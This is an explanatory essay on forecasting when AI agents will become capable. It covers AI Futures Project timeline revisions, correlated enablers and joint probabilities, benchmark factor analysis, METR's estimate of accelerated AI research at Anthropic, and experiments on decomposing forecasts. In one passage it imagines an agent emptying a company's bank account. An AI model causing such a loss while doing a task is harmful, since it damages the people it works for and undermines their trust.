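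A trend in uplift can also hide a gap that hasn't yet become the main obstacle. Brendan Halstead, the third author, suggested that coding might eventually be limited by how far companies can trust agents' judgment and motives. Problems with both already reduce uplift, so the trend reflects some of their effect. But if judgment and motives improve more slowly than technical skill, they will limit uplift more and more, and it will fall below the trend.

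The other new measure was revenue. The forecasters related the leading AI company's sales to its models' capability and guessed what sales would be when an automated coder arrived. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it also depends on profit margins and how much computing power a company devotes to customers. No one knows what level of sales would correspond to fully automated coding.

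Kokotajlo was struck that all three measures gave him nearly the same date. Their agreement is weaker support than agreement among three independent forecasts would be, because he chose the inputs for each and all three fed into the same model. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledged that the forecasters might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

| Median date for an automated coder | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
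|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | none |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | none |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts again in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they reported that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress down. This milestone is harder than an automated coder because it includes choosing the experiments. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most optimistic of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their forecasts mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. In all of the forecasters' August models, a speed-up from AI as large as the one they inferred from that estimate had less than a 4% chance.

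### What the list was good for

According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because the argument about benchmarks and gaps had convinced him. He thought events such as the slowdown in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had probably made him open to it. The list of gaps also let FutureSearch show exactly where it disagreed, which the dates 2030 and 2033 alone would not have done.

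Estimating the time for each gap was much less useful for learning from events. Lifland and Jurkovic had described each milestone precisely, but they noted that no existing benchmark could show when agents reached the later ones. Without such tests, nobody can tell whether closing the feedback gap took three months, as Jurkovic estimated, or 18, as FutureSearch did. The forecasters revised their dates repeatedly over the next year and a half, using evidence about horizons, uplift, revenue and the speed of research, all of which people had tried to measure. A forecaster who lists gaps for the bookkeeping agent should therefore choose a test for each one now, such as whether an agent can recall a supplier's terms after 60 days, and record the results as new agents come out.

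She should also spend as much effort on estimating the pace of progress as on the list of gaps. Doubling the pace cuts Lifland's estimate from 42.5 months to about 21 and FutureSearch's from 75 to about 37. Deleting the longest gap would shorten either estimate by less.

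## How much depends on whether the advances share a cause

If the pace of AI progress doubles or halves, every gap on the forecaster's list changes with it, so her estimates for memory, tool use, error recovery and price will all be wrong in the same direction. A common driver is a cause that moves several enablers together, such as more computing power or a better training method. A strong common driver can change the probability of the bookkeeping agent as much as large revisions to the separate estimates would.

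### Four enablers at 70% each

Suppose each of the agent's four enablers has a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. If they are independent, the chance that all four arrive is 0.7⁴, or 24%. If the forecaster knows nothing about how they are connected, she can say only that the answer lies between 0% and 70%. It can't be above 70%, because every future that contains all four enablers contains memory. It can be as low as zero because each enabler is missing from 30% of possible futures. Four times 30% is 120%, which is enough for every future to lack at least one. The general limits are

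p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1) ≤ P(all n) ≤ the smallest p

with zero as the lower limit whenever the left side is negative. At 90% for each of four enablers, the limits are 60% and 90%, and independence gives 66%. Connections between enablers matter less when each one is nearly certain.

Now add a common driver. Suppose there is a 60% chance that computing power and research keep growing at their recent pace. If they do, each enabler has a 95% chance of arriving in time, and if they don't, each has a 32.5% chance. Within each of these two cases, the enablers are independent. The probability of any one enabler is still 70%:

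60% × 95% + 40% × 32.5% = 57% + 13% = 70%

But the probability of all four has doubled:

60% × 0.95⁴ + 40% × 0.325⁴ = 48.9% + 0.4% ≈ 49%

To reach 49% with independent enablers, the forecaster would have to raise all four estimates from 70% to 84%. The difference grows with the number of enablers.

| How the enablers are connected | All of four arrive | All of eight arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Failures overlap as little as possible | 0% | 0% |
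| Independent | 24% | 6% |
| Common driver, as above | 49% | 40% |
| All arrive or fail together | 70% | 70% |

The chain rule gives the same 49% (70% × 83% × 90% × 93%). Each factor is higher than the last because each arrival is evidence that the driver is still at work. The probability of that starts at 60%, rises to 81% after the first enabler arrives, and reaches 97% after the third. Critics of multiplying stage probabilities say forecasters leave out this adjustment.

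A weaker driver makes less difference. If each enabler has an 85% chance when the driver continues and 47.5% when it stops, each is again 70% likely overall, but all four arrive together only 33% of the time. The forecaster can't determine which of these answers is right by improving her estimates of the separate probabilities. To find out what she believes, she can ask herself how likely good error recovery is if good memory fails to arrive. With the stronger driver, the probability is 39% if memory fails to arrive and 83% if it does. If she says 70% in both cases, she is treating the two as independent.

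### The latest of several arrival times

Shared causes also affect dates. Suppose the wait for each enabler averages three years and follows an exponential distribution, which means that the chance of arrival in the next month stays the same however long people have waited. With four independent waits running at once, the first enabler arrives after an average of 3 ÷ 4 years. Three are then left, so the next takes another 3 ÷ 3 years, and so on:

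3 × (1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) = 6.25 years

If the four enablers always arrive together, the average wait is three years. The median wait is 2.1 years in that case and 5.5 years if they arrive independently, so a forecaster writing in December 2026 would predict either the start of 2029 or mid-2032 from the same estimates for each enabler.

This example is extreme because exponential waits are very uncertain. If each date followed a bell curve with an average of three years and a standard deviation of one, the last of four independent enablers would arrive after about four years. Better information about each date can therefore make the capability's expected date earlier even if no average changes. In a gap model such as the one behind AI 2027, the average total is the sum of the average gaps, whether or not the gaps are correlated.

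### How closely AI abilities rise together

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general ability to explain this. Researchers have since applied factor analysis, the method that grew out of his work, to language models. They treat each model as a person and each benchmark as a test, and look for a few hidden quantities that would account for the scores. In people, the first such quantity typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). The share is usually larger in language models, and was 65.6% in a study of 591 models on 12 tests (Ilić and Gignac, 2023, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*).

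Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Benchmarks from different fields, such as mathematics and coding, agreed almost as well (0.68) as benchmarks from the same field (0.79). This agreement is the basis for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, acknowledges that one number can't fully describe a model but reports that such a number predicts most benchmark scores well.

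Computing power is one likely shared cause. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan et al., 2024) found that within each model family, the main components of ability rise linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for the correlation between benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on everything, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers invest in each because customers want them all. Both would produce similar scores. Epoch saw slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, smaller component of the scores, which it named "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models. Those models were good at agentic tasks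 but weaker at vision and mathematics, which matched what Anthropic had chosen to work on. In the contingent world, advances still share a cause in investment, but it is a less reliable basis for forecasting because a company could keep spending heavily while neglecting long-term memory.

Some of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones, since a model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost any test. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations with complete scores on 12 benchmarks. The main factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks had in common, and release date alone explained half of the differences between models on that factor. Removing the effect of date from every score lowered the factor's share to about 60%. Zhu adapted this step from *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*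 (Kearns, 2026), where adjusting for model size in an older set of models lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

The general factor may also be weakening. Krakauer found that, on four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models released in the year to March 2024, but 64% after September 2024, when companies began releasing models specialized in step-by-step reasoning. The 64% figure comes from only four models, so it is weak evidence of a decline.

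Abilities can share a strong general factor and still differ greatly in level. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that models given an adapted version of a standard adult intelligence test scored at or above the 98th percentile of people on verbal comprehension and working memory, but below the 1st on perceptual reasoning. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) asked models to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes they had ruled out. GPT-5 scored 0.63 when given an image of the boxes and 0.99 when also given a text description that added no new information.

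These weak spots tend to be the same from one system to the next. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found that systems differed in overall level but had similar strengths and weaknesses, with action planning among the weakest abilities. Planning can therefore improve in step with language for years and still reach its threshold much later. Developers can also hide a weakness by working around it. As Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) observed in *A Definition of AGI*, letting a model look things up in stored documents can make its memory look better than it is.

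### Correlated scores and correlated errors

These benchmark correlations measure only whether models that score well on one test also score well on another, so the forecaster can't use them directly in the calculation for four enablers. For that, she needs to know whether an error in her forecast of when memory will arrive would come with an error in the same direction about price.

Two scores can be highly correlated even when the errors in forecasting them are independent. Suppose memory and tool-use scores both rise by ten points a year for ten years, and each also varies randomly by about five points, independently of the other. The correlation between the scores will be about 0.97 because both rise over time. A forecaster who knows the trends will typically misjudge each arrival date by about half a year, but her two errors will be unrelated. She should therefore multiply the two probabilities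 to get the chance that both advances have arrived by a given date.

Forecast errors for two traits can also be positively correlated when the traits themselves are negatively correlated across models. Accuracy and low price are an example, since the more accurate models on sale in any one month usually cost more. But a chip shortage could delay both accurate agents and cheap ones, and a forecaster who didn't foresee it would predict both too early.

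Zhu's adjustment for release date comes closer to what the forecaster needs, because forecasting errors are also departures from a trend. But many of the remaining differences are between models of about the same age, such as a company's large and small models. The fact that the large model is better at everything is weak evidence about whether the whole field will be early or late.

The best evidence would be a comparison of old forecasts for many separate abilities with the dates those abilities arrived, but nobody seems to have published one. The nearest substitute is a change of pace in several measures at once. Epoch AI tracked four measures, including its index and METR's time horizon, and found that several sped up around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024. Forecasts that extended the old trends would have given dates that were too late for every measure that sped up.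 This is evidence that advances in programming and mathematics share a cause, but not that everything a company needs from an agent does.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI's help with AI research could cause another such change. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined unpublished data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the company's use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

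Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which progress has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

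METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR was confident the cause was not faster growth in the computing power used for training.

Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster. METR took no payment and disclosed the redactions, which is some reassurance, but the central estimate depends on METR's judgment to a degree that METR regretted.

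Even the rough estimate helps show how forecasting errors can be correlated. Suppose a forecaster expected memory, error recovery and tool use each to take another 24 months at the old pace. At twice the pace they take 12 months, at 1.3 times they take about 18, and at three times they take eight. She doesn't know which speed-up is right, but the same one applies to all three abilities to the extent that they depend on the same research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If METR is right, anyone who used Greenblatt's figure was too pessimistic about every ability that responds to faster research.

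The data have other possible explanations. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (November 2026) that the pace of progress in OpenAI's models also doubled in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have caused it. That doubling is usually attributed to OpenAI starting to train models to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning, and the same change could explain Anthropic's doubling a year later. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) found that the scores also fit a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate.

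A new training method or a larger model would also be a shared cause, since either can improve many abilities at once. The explanations differ more in what they imply about future progress. A new training method might raise the pace of progress once, whereas AI that helps build better AI could keep raising it.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much help AI must be giving if it has doubled overall progress. Progress depends on computing power and on better algorithms, and growth in computing power hasn't sped up. Algorithms must therefore be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times, and she used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for the uncertainty about METR's estimate. Finding better algorithms requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

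speed-up in algorithms = √(speed-up in researchers' work)

and researchers must be working 4 to 9 times as fast. Because new improvements get harder to find, Cotra put the present figure at perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

The square root also shows how the driver might weaken. If experiments become the main constraint, even a large increase in the speed of researchers' work will add little. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argued that a doubling of progress already rules out the strongest version of this worry, but that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. As Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, though METR's analysis of bottlenecks is redacted. In the four-enabler example, this dispute is about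 the 60% chance that the driver continues. Raising that chance to 80%, with the other inputs unchanged, would raise the chance of all four enablers from 49% to 65%.

### Requirements with causes of their own

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. A company that hands its accounts to an agent also needs things that faster research may hardly affect. Regulators might require a person to approve each large payment. The company's auditors might want to watch the agent through a full financial year before they trust its books. And nobody can tell whether the agent was right to press a supplier for a discount until the supplier decides whether to renew the contract. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) mentions other influences on whether companies automate a job, including how much well-organized past data they have and whether people try to protect the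 work. The lag is already visible in physical jobs. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, even as scores on software benchmarks rise rapidly.

A shared cause can lower a joint probability as well as raise it. Suppose the forecaster adds permission from regulators as a fifth requirement, with a 70% chance that does not depend on the driver. The probability of the agent falls from 49% to 35%. But if rapid progress alarms legislators, permission might have a 60% chance when the driver continues and an 85% chance when it stops. The overall chance of permission is still 70%, but the probability of the agent is now 30%, because the conditions that produce the technology make permission less likely.

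Non-technical requirements can also share a cause of their own. One widely reported case of an agent emptying a company's bank account could alarm regulators and auditors in the same week. If permission and trust each have a 70% chance and are independent of the technical enablers, the probability that the agent arrives is 24% if they are also independent of each other, and 35% if they always occur together. Grouping the requirements by cause will therefore produce a better forecast than applying one correlation to the whole list.

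Some of these requirements also take a fixed amount of calendar time. Suppose a gap of 24 months consists of 12 months of research and a 12-month trial for the auditors. Doubling the pace of research shortens the gap to 18 months. Making research ten times as fast would still leave a gap of about 13 months, because the trial would still take 12.

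## Experiments comparing decomposed and holistic estimates

Grouping requirements by cause helps a forecaster combine her estimates but doesn't make them more accurate. Splitting a forecast is worthwhile only if people judge the parts more accurately than the whole. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s, mostly by asking for quantities people don't know offhand, such as how many packs of Polaroid film Americans used in a year. One group guesses the total, while another guesses the parts, perhaps the number of camera owners and how many packs each one buys, and the experimenter multiplies them.

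In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) reanalysed two of these studies. They suspected that decomposition helps mainly when the answer is a very large number that people have little feel for. They measured error as a ratio, so an estimate of either half or double the true value has an error of 2. For six large, uncertain quantities in one study, such as the amount of mail that post offices handled, direct estimates were typically off by a factor of 99 and decomposed ones by a factor of 3. For three such quantities in the other study, the factors were 18 and 5.7. On six other problems, decomposition made no overall difference. It was slightly less accurate on five, including the numbers of physicians and marriages, and more accurate on one.

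The pair formed these groups after they knew the results, and five of the 16 problems in one study fitted neither group. They therefore ran a new experiment with 280 people who answered advertisements in a student newspaper in Oregon.

| Quantity (United States unless stated) | True value | Error of direct estimates | Error of decomposed estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car accidents a year | 24 million | 93 | 1.9 |
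| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide a year | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made a year | 23 million | 20 | 16 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made a year | 124 million | 17 | 10 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 17 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| Bank failures | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Immigrants from Argentina a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.7 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
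| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Decomposition improved estimates of five of the six large numbers and worsened estimates of three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong called the gain on large numbers roughly 20-fold, but they got that figure by subtracting one method's error from the other's. Dividing the errors gives a typical gain of about fourfold, and only three of the five improvements were statistically significant. MacGregor and Armstrong also cite a 1993 experiment by Hora, Dodd and Hora, in which decomposition improved estimates of three quantities of at least eight digits, including a drugstore chain's sales in Hawaii.

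The question about Argentine immigrants shows how splitting a question into parts can go wrong. People's estimates of each part varied as widely as their estimates of the answer, so multiplying the parts compounded large errors. Splitting works best when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole and the estimates aren't all too high or all too low. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high.

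In *Divide and conquer?* (1993), Henrion, Fischer and Mullin had some people estimate almanac quantities directly and others estimate components. MacGregor and Armstrong report that the participants said they found the components easier to estimate than the whole. But people's confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. In the Oregon experiment, participants expected 39% of their direct estimates to be within 10% of the truth, and 11% were. For decomposed questions, they expected 33%, and 9% were.

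### When parts add up instead of multiplying

Software teams face a similar choice when they estimate how long a project will take. They can judge the project as a whole (top-down) or add up estimates for each task (bottom-up). Magne Jørgensen compared the two methods in a 2004 study of seven teams, each of which estimated one project top-down and another bottom-up. Top-down estimates tended to be accurate only when a team could recall a very similar project it had already finished, so he advised teams to add up the tasks otherwise. The sample was tiny, but the advice makes sense because a finished project's total includes the delays that teams don't think to list.

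*The Sum and Its Parts*, by Kremer, Siemsen and Thomas, reports a much larger experiment on how the relationship between the parts affects the result. Students saw 80 periods of past sales and then forecast the next 30, one period at a time. Some forecast the combined sales of two products directly. Others forecast each product separately, and the researchers added the two forecasts. In a further version, a different person forecast each product.

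| How the two products' sales move | Average error, total forecast directly | Same person forecasts both parts | Different people forecast the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 89 | 84 | 83 |
| Up and down together | 124 | 120 | 112 |
| One rises as the other falls | 19 | 45 | 59 |

When one product gains what the other loses, the total hardly changes. Students who saw only the total made good forecasts, while those who forecast each product separately reacted to swings that cancelled out in the total. In a second experiment, Kremer and colleagues found that people failed to use correlations between the products even when those correlations were informative.

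An AI agent's reliability and low price resemble the products that replace each other, since a company can trade one for the other. The price of an acceptable result may therefore change more steadily than either and be easier to forecast. The row for products that move together shows that one person's errors about related parts tend to be in the same direction, and that dividing the parts among several people reduced the effect of those errors.

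### Support theory and fault trees

Splitting an event can also change how likely it seems, even when the split adds no information. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation in 1994, which they called support theory. People judge descriptions of events by how much evidence each description brings to mind, which the theory calls its support, s. The judged probability that A rather than B is true is

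P(A rather than B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

The important assumption is that a general description has no more support than its parts do when people consider them separately:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Tversky and Koehler asked students how likely various causes were for a randomly chosen death in the United States. Those who judged natural causes as a single category gave an average estimate of 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average estimates added up to 73%. The estimate for unnatural causes rose from 32% to 53% when students judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately. Natural causes account for more than 90% of American deaths, so splitting the categories made the estimate for natural causes more accurate and the estimate for unnatural causes less accurate.

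The bookkeeping agent might fail to arrive because any one of its requirements, such as memory, error recovery or a low price, is late. Support theory predicts that people who consider these failures one by one will judge failure more likely than people who consider the agent as a whole. This is experimental support for the suspicion that long lists of requirements lower forecasts. The lower forecast isn't necessarily worse, because the person who judged the whole may have forgotten a real obstacle.

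People can underestimate the causes that a decomposition leaves out, as Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed in 1978. They gave people a fault tree, a branching diagram of the reasons a car might not start, and asked how often each branch was the cause. The full tree included the battery, the starter, the fuel system, the ignition, the engine and vandalism, plus a branch for everything else. People gave that last branch 8%. Another group saw a tree without the starter, ignition and vandalism branches. Their estimate for "everything else" should have risen to 47% to cover the missing causes, but it rose to only 14%. Experienced mechanics also underestimated what was missing. People also thought a branch mattered more when it was presented as two.

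A forecaster is therefore likely to assign too low a probability to an "other obstacles" entry in a list of obstacles, or to an "other routes" entry in a list of ways to reach the goal. Steven Sloman and colleagues also found in 2004 that naming untypical examples of an event could make it seem less likely than describing it only as a whole, perhaps because untypical examples draw attention away from common ones.

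The choice of dates on a survey form can also affect estimates. People tend to start by dividing probability equally among the options and then adjust too little, which Fox and Clemen call partition dependence in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). Suppose a survey asks whether the agent will arrive in 2027, 2028, 2029, or 2030 or later. An equal split gives a 75% chance of arrival before 2030. If the options are instead before 2030, 2030 to 2034, 2035 to 2039, or 2040 or later, an equal split gives only a 25% chance.

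### Multiplying probabilities for one event

None of these experiments tests Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's method of multiplying conditional probabilities for a single yes-or-no event. Lawrence and colleagues noted in a 2006 review of judgmental forecasting that few studies had compared decomposed forecasts with those of a control group. The successes they described were in time-series forecasting, where it helped to estimate the trend, seasonal pattern and random component separately, or to estimate the effect of each special event. They also repeated a warning that splitting can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole or the extra questions tire people.

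*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a forum post that quotes the review at length, points out that a sales trend is very different from a chain of yes-or-no events. The post's original title criticized the evidence for decomposition, but its author changed it after a reader objected that the evidence against decomposition seemed just as weak.

*The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability* (Wright, Saunders and Ayton, 1988) is the closest test with people and one of the oldest. In the study, 36 people forecast real events, both single and compound, and gave the separate and conditional probabilities from which the compound forecasts could be rebuilt. The rebuilt forecasts were no better calibrated than the direct ones, and did not separate events that happened from events that didn't any better. With only 36 untrained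 people, the study can't rule out a modest benefit from decomposition, but it gives no sign of a large one.

A different way of splitting did better. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) reports two experiments in which business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions. Instead of judging a statement A directly, they judged it with the help of a related event B:

P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B)

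The decomposed estimates were more accurate than direct ones, and more consistent when the students answered the questions again. The formula takes a weighted average of two conditional estimates, which tends to cancel random errors. If B has a 50% chance and the conditional estimates are each off by about ten percentage points, independently, their average will typically be off by about seven.

Multiplying estimates increases the relative error. If four factors are each off by about 20%, independently, their product is typically off by about 40%. If all four are 20% too high, the product is more than double the correct value. In *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, MacGregor warned that multiplying is especially sensitive to errors in the same direction, and advised forecasters to split a question only when they can judge the parts more accurately or more confidently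 than the whole.

A forecaster can check whether her probabilities are consistent. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes a test in which the forecaster estimates P(A), P(B given A) and P(A and B) separately. Estimates of 80%, 75% and 70% are inconsistent, because the first two multiply to 60%, and a bettor could profit from the difference. But passing the test is weak evidence of accuracy. Wright and colleagues found that the people with the most consistent probabilities were not reliably the best forecasters.

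Forecasting tournaments have produced far more data on yes-or-no events. Philip Tetlock, who ran the best known of them, recommends breaking hard questions into parts. His research team found that brief training made forecasters more accurate, but the training taught several techniques at once, so the gain can't be credited to decomposition.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing forecasts of combined events. Half of the 1,000 questions given to language models were about pairs of events, and the models of the time did significantly worse on these than on single events. Skilled human forecasters answered only the single questions, and the researchers multiplied their answers to get forecasts for the pairs, as if the events were independent. Across single and paired questions, the humans had a Brier score of 0.076 and GPT-4o had 0.130, where lower is better.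 Multiplication can work on random pairs because many are unrelated, like American share prices and the football World Cup, but advances in AI are much more likely to depend on one another.

### Language models that forecast with sub-questions

Language models make larger experiments practical, because researchers can have the same model forecast hundreds of events both ways. The simplest approach is to tell the model to split the question. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 38 prompts on four models with 100 questions. Telling the models to break the event into parts made their Brier scores 0.007 worse on average, and telling them to split the time period made the scores 0.008 better. Neither difference was statistically significant. Telling the models to reason in a Bayesian way, by revising a starting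 probability as each piece of evidence comes in, made scores significantly worse, by 0.030.

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write three to five sub-questions for each of 500 forecasting questions. GPT-5 researched and forecast the sub-questions, and Gemini 3 Pro read the results before making the main forecast. With these results, Gemini's Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the questions, the version with sub-questions did better in 94% of the samples.

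Gemini could use the sub-forecasts in any way, so this experiment didn't test multiplying them. It also didn't isolate the benefit of splitting the question, because the version with sub-questions had more research behind it, some of it done two days later, when more news was available. A fairer comparison would give the version without sub-questions the same amount of extra research on the same days.

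An experiment would also have to be large to detect such a small gain. The forum post suggested that four people could test multiplication in under six hours by making 70 forecasts, some decomposed and some not. If scores vary between questions as much as Gemini's did, two groups of 35 forecasts would often differ by 0.05 by chance, which is more than five times the gain Bosse and colleagues found.

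Splitting the evidence instead of the event improved forecasts most consistently. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, had models start with a probability from a simple quantitative calculation, such as one based on a share's past price movements. The models then listed relevant facts that the calculation left out and gave each a number by which to multiply the odds (the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't).

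Suppose the starting probability is 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. A fact that multiplies the odds by 1.5 raises them to even, or 50%, and a second such fact raises the probability to 60%. But if both facts are reports of the same investment, the probability should still be 50%. The procedure therefore required the models to merge or drop facts that shared a cause.

GPT-5.4 forecast better with this method than when it searched the web and weighed the evidence in prose. Its Brier score fell from 0.134 to 0.123 on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and from 0.103 to 0.087 on questions from Kalshi, another prediction market. On Polymarket, the gain was large for cryptocurrency prices (0.160 to 0.126) and tiny for sports (0.254 to 0.252). The procedure also made the models choose a formula, look up its inputs and run the calculation in code, so much of the benefit may have come from a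 better starting probability. Still, adjusting for the extra facts improved on the starting probability in every comparison Cao and colleagues ran.

Sub-questions help only if they are informative, and models are not very good at finding informative ones. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for sub-questions about 293 prediction-market questions. They scored each sub-question by how much the market moved when its answer became known. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits of information, compared with 0.007 for a randomly chosen moment and 0.129 for the best moment in hindsight.

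Small differences in wording greatly changed how many bits a sub-question captured. One market was on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Claude's sub-question was whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and it captured 0.135 bits when they arrested two people. DeepSeek's sub-question also required a suspect to be charged. It captured only 0.002 bits because the charges came four days later, after the market had reacted.

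When Dai and colleagues told other models the answers to Claude's sub-questions, those models' Brier scores improved from 0.198 to 0.176. This experiment measures how much it helps to know the answers. A real forecaster would have to guess them, and the experiment doesn't measure how much that helps.

Models also struggle to predict what their own forecasts will depend on. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict where their forecasts would disagree, then had models forecast the same events many times. For one basketball game, a model predicted that free throws would be decisive, but its forecasts disagreed about how many turnovers a team had forced in an earlier game. Overall, the predicted points matched the real ones less often than a random shuffle would have. Most of the models were small, and a point that divides forecasts may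 not be what decides the event. But the result suggests that it helps to make several complete forecasts first, by different people if possible, and then split the question where they disagree.

### Which parts of an AI forecast to split

The best evidence for decomposition concerns huge, unfamiliar quantities, unlike the arrival date of the bookkeeping agent. A forecaster who says 2029 might be wrong by several years, but not by a factor of 93, so decomposition probably won't help her as much as it did with car accidents. Some quantities within AI forecasts span many orders of magnitude, such as the computing power that transformative AGI would need or the number of chips the world would have to make. Decomposition suits those much better, provided that the parts are easier to estimate.

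Some parts of the agent are easier to forecast than others. A month's bookkeeping costs roughly the amount of text the model must process multiplied by the price of processing it. A forecaster can measure the amount of text in a trial and look up past prices. Memory over several months is harder to forecast because there is no long series of test results. If she is as unsure about memory as about the whole agent, giving memory a separate probability is like estimating the number of Argentine immigrants from quantities that nobody knows.

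AI forecasts also tend to fail the condition about errors, since a common driver would make her too early or too late on several enablers at once. She can handle this with the kind of splitting that worked for the business students, by taking the driver as the related event. Suppose she gives a 60% chance that computing power and research keep growing at their recent pace until the end of 2028. She then judges the whole agent twice, and gives it an 80% chance if they do and a 5% chance if they don't:

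60% × 80% + 40% × 5% = 50%

She would get the same answer by multiplying four factors of 84%. If she were ten points too pessimistic about each factor, the product would fall to 30%. If she were ten points too low on both the driver and the 80%, and gave the agent no chance without the driver, she would get 35%. Estimating through the driver therefore protects her only slightly better against her own pessimism. Its larger advantage is that she doesn't have to guess how memory, error recovery and price depend on one another, which Kremer and colleagues found people bad at even with 80 periods of data in front of them.

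## Past technologies that needed several advances at once

Most of the experiments on decomposition asked people about quantities that somebody had already counted, but forecasts about AI agents look years ahead. The longest record of such forecasts comes from older technologies. Powered flight, the videophone, the handheld computer and the driverless car each needed several advances, and people made confident predictions about all of them. Because enablers are easy to list once a technology has succeeded, a forecaster needs to know which ones people named beforehand and how accurate their predicted dates were.

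### Powered flight

In September 1901, Wilbur Wright told a meeting of engineers in Chicago that flying required wings that could hold a machine up, an engine that could drive it through the air, and a way for the pilot to balance and steer. He thought others had made some progress on the first two, and said the age of flying machines would arrive once somebody solved the third.

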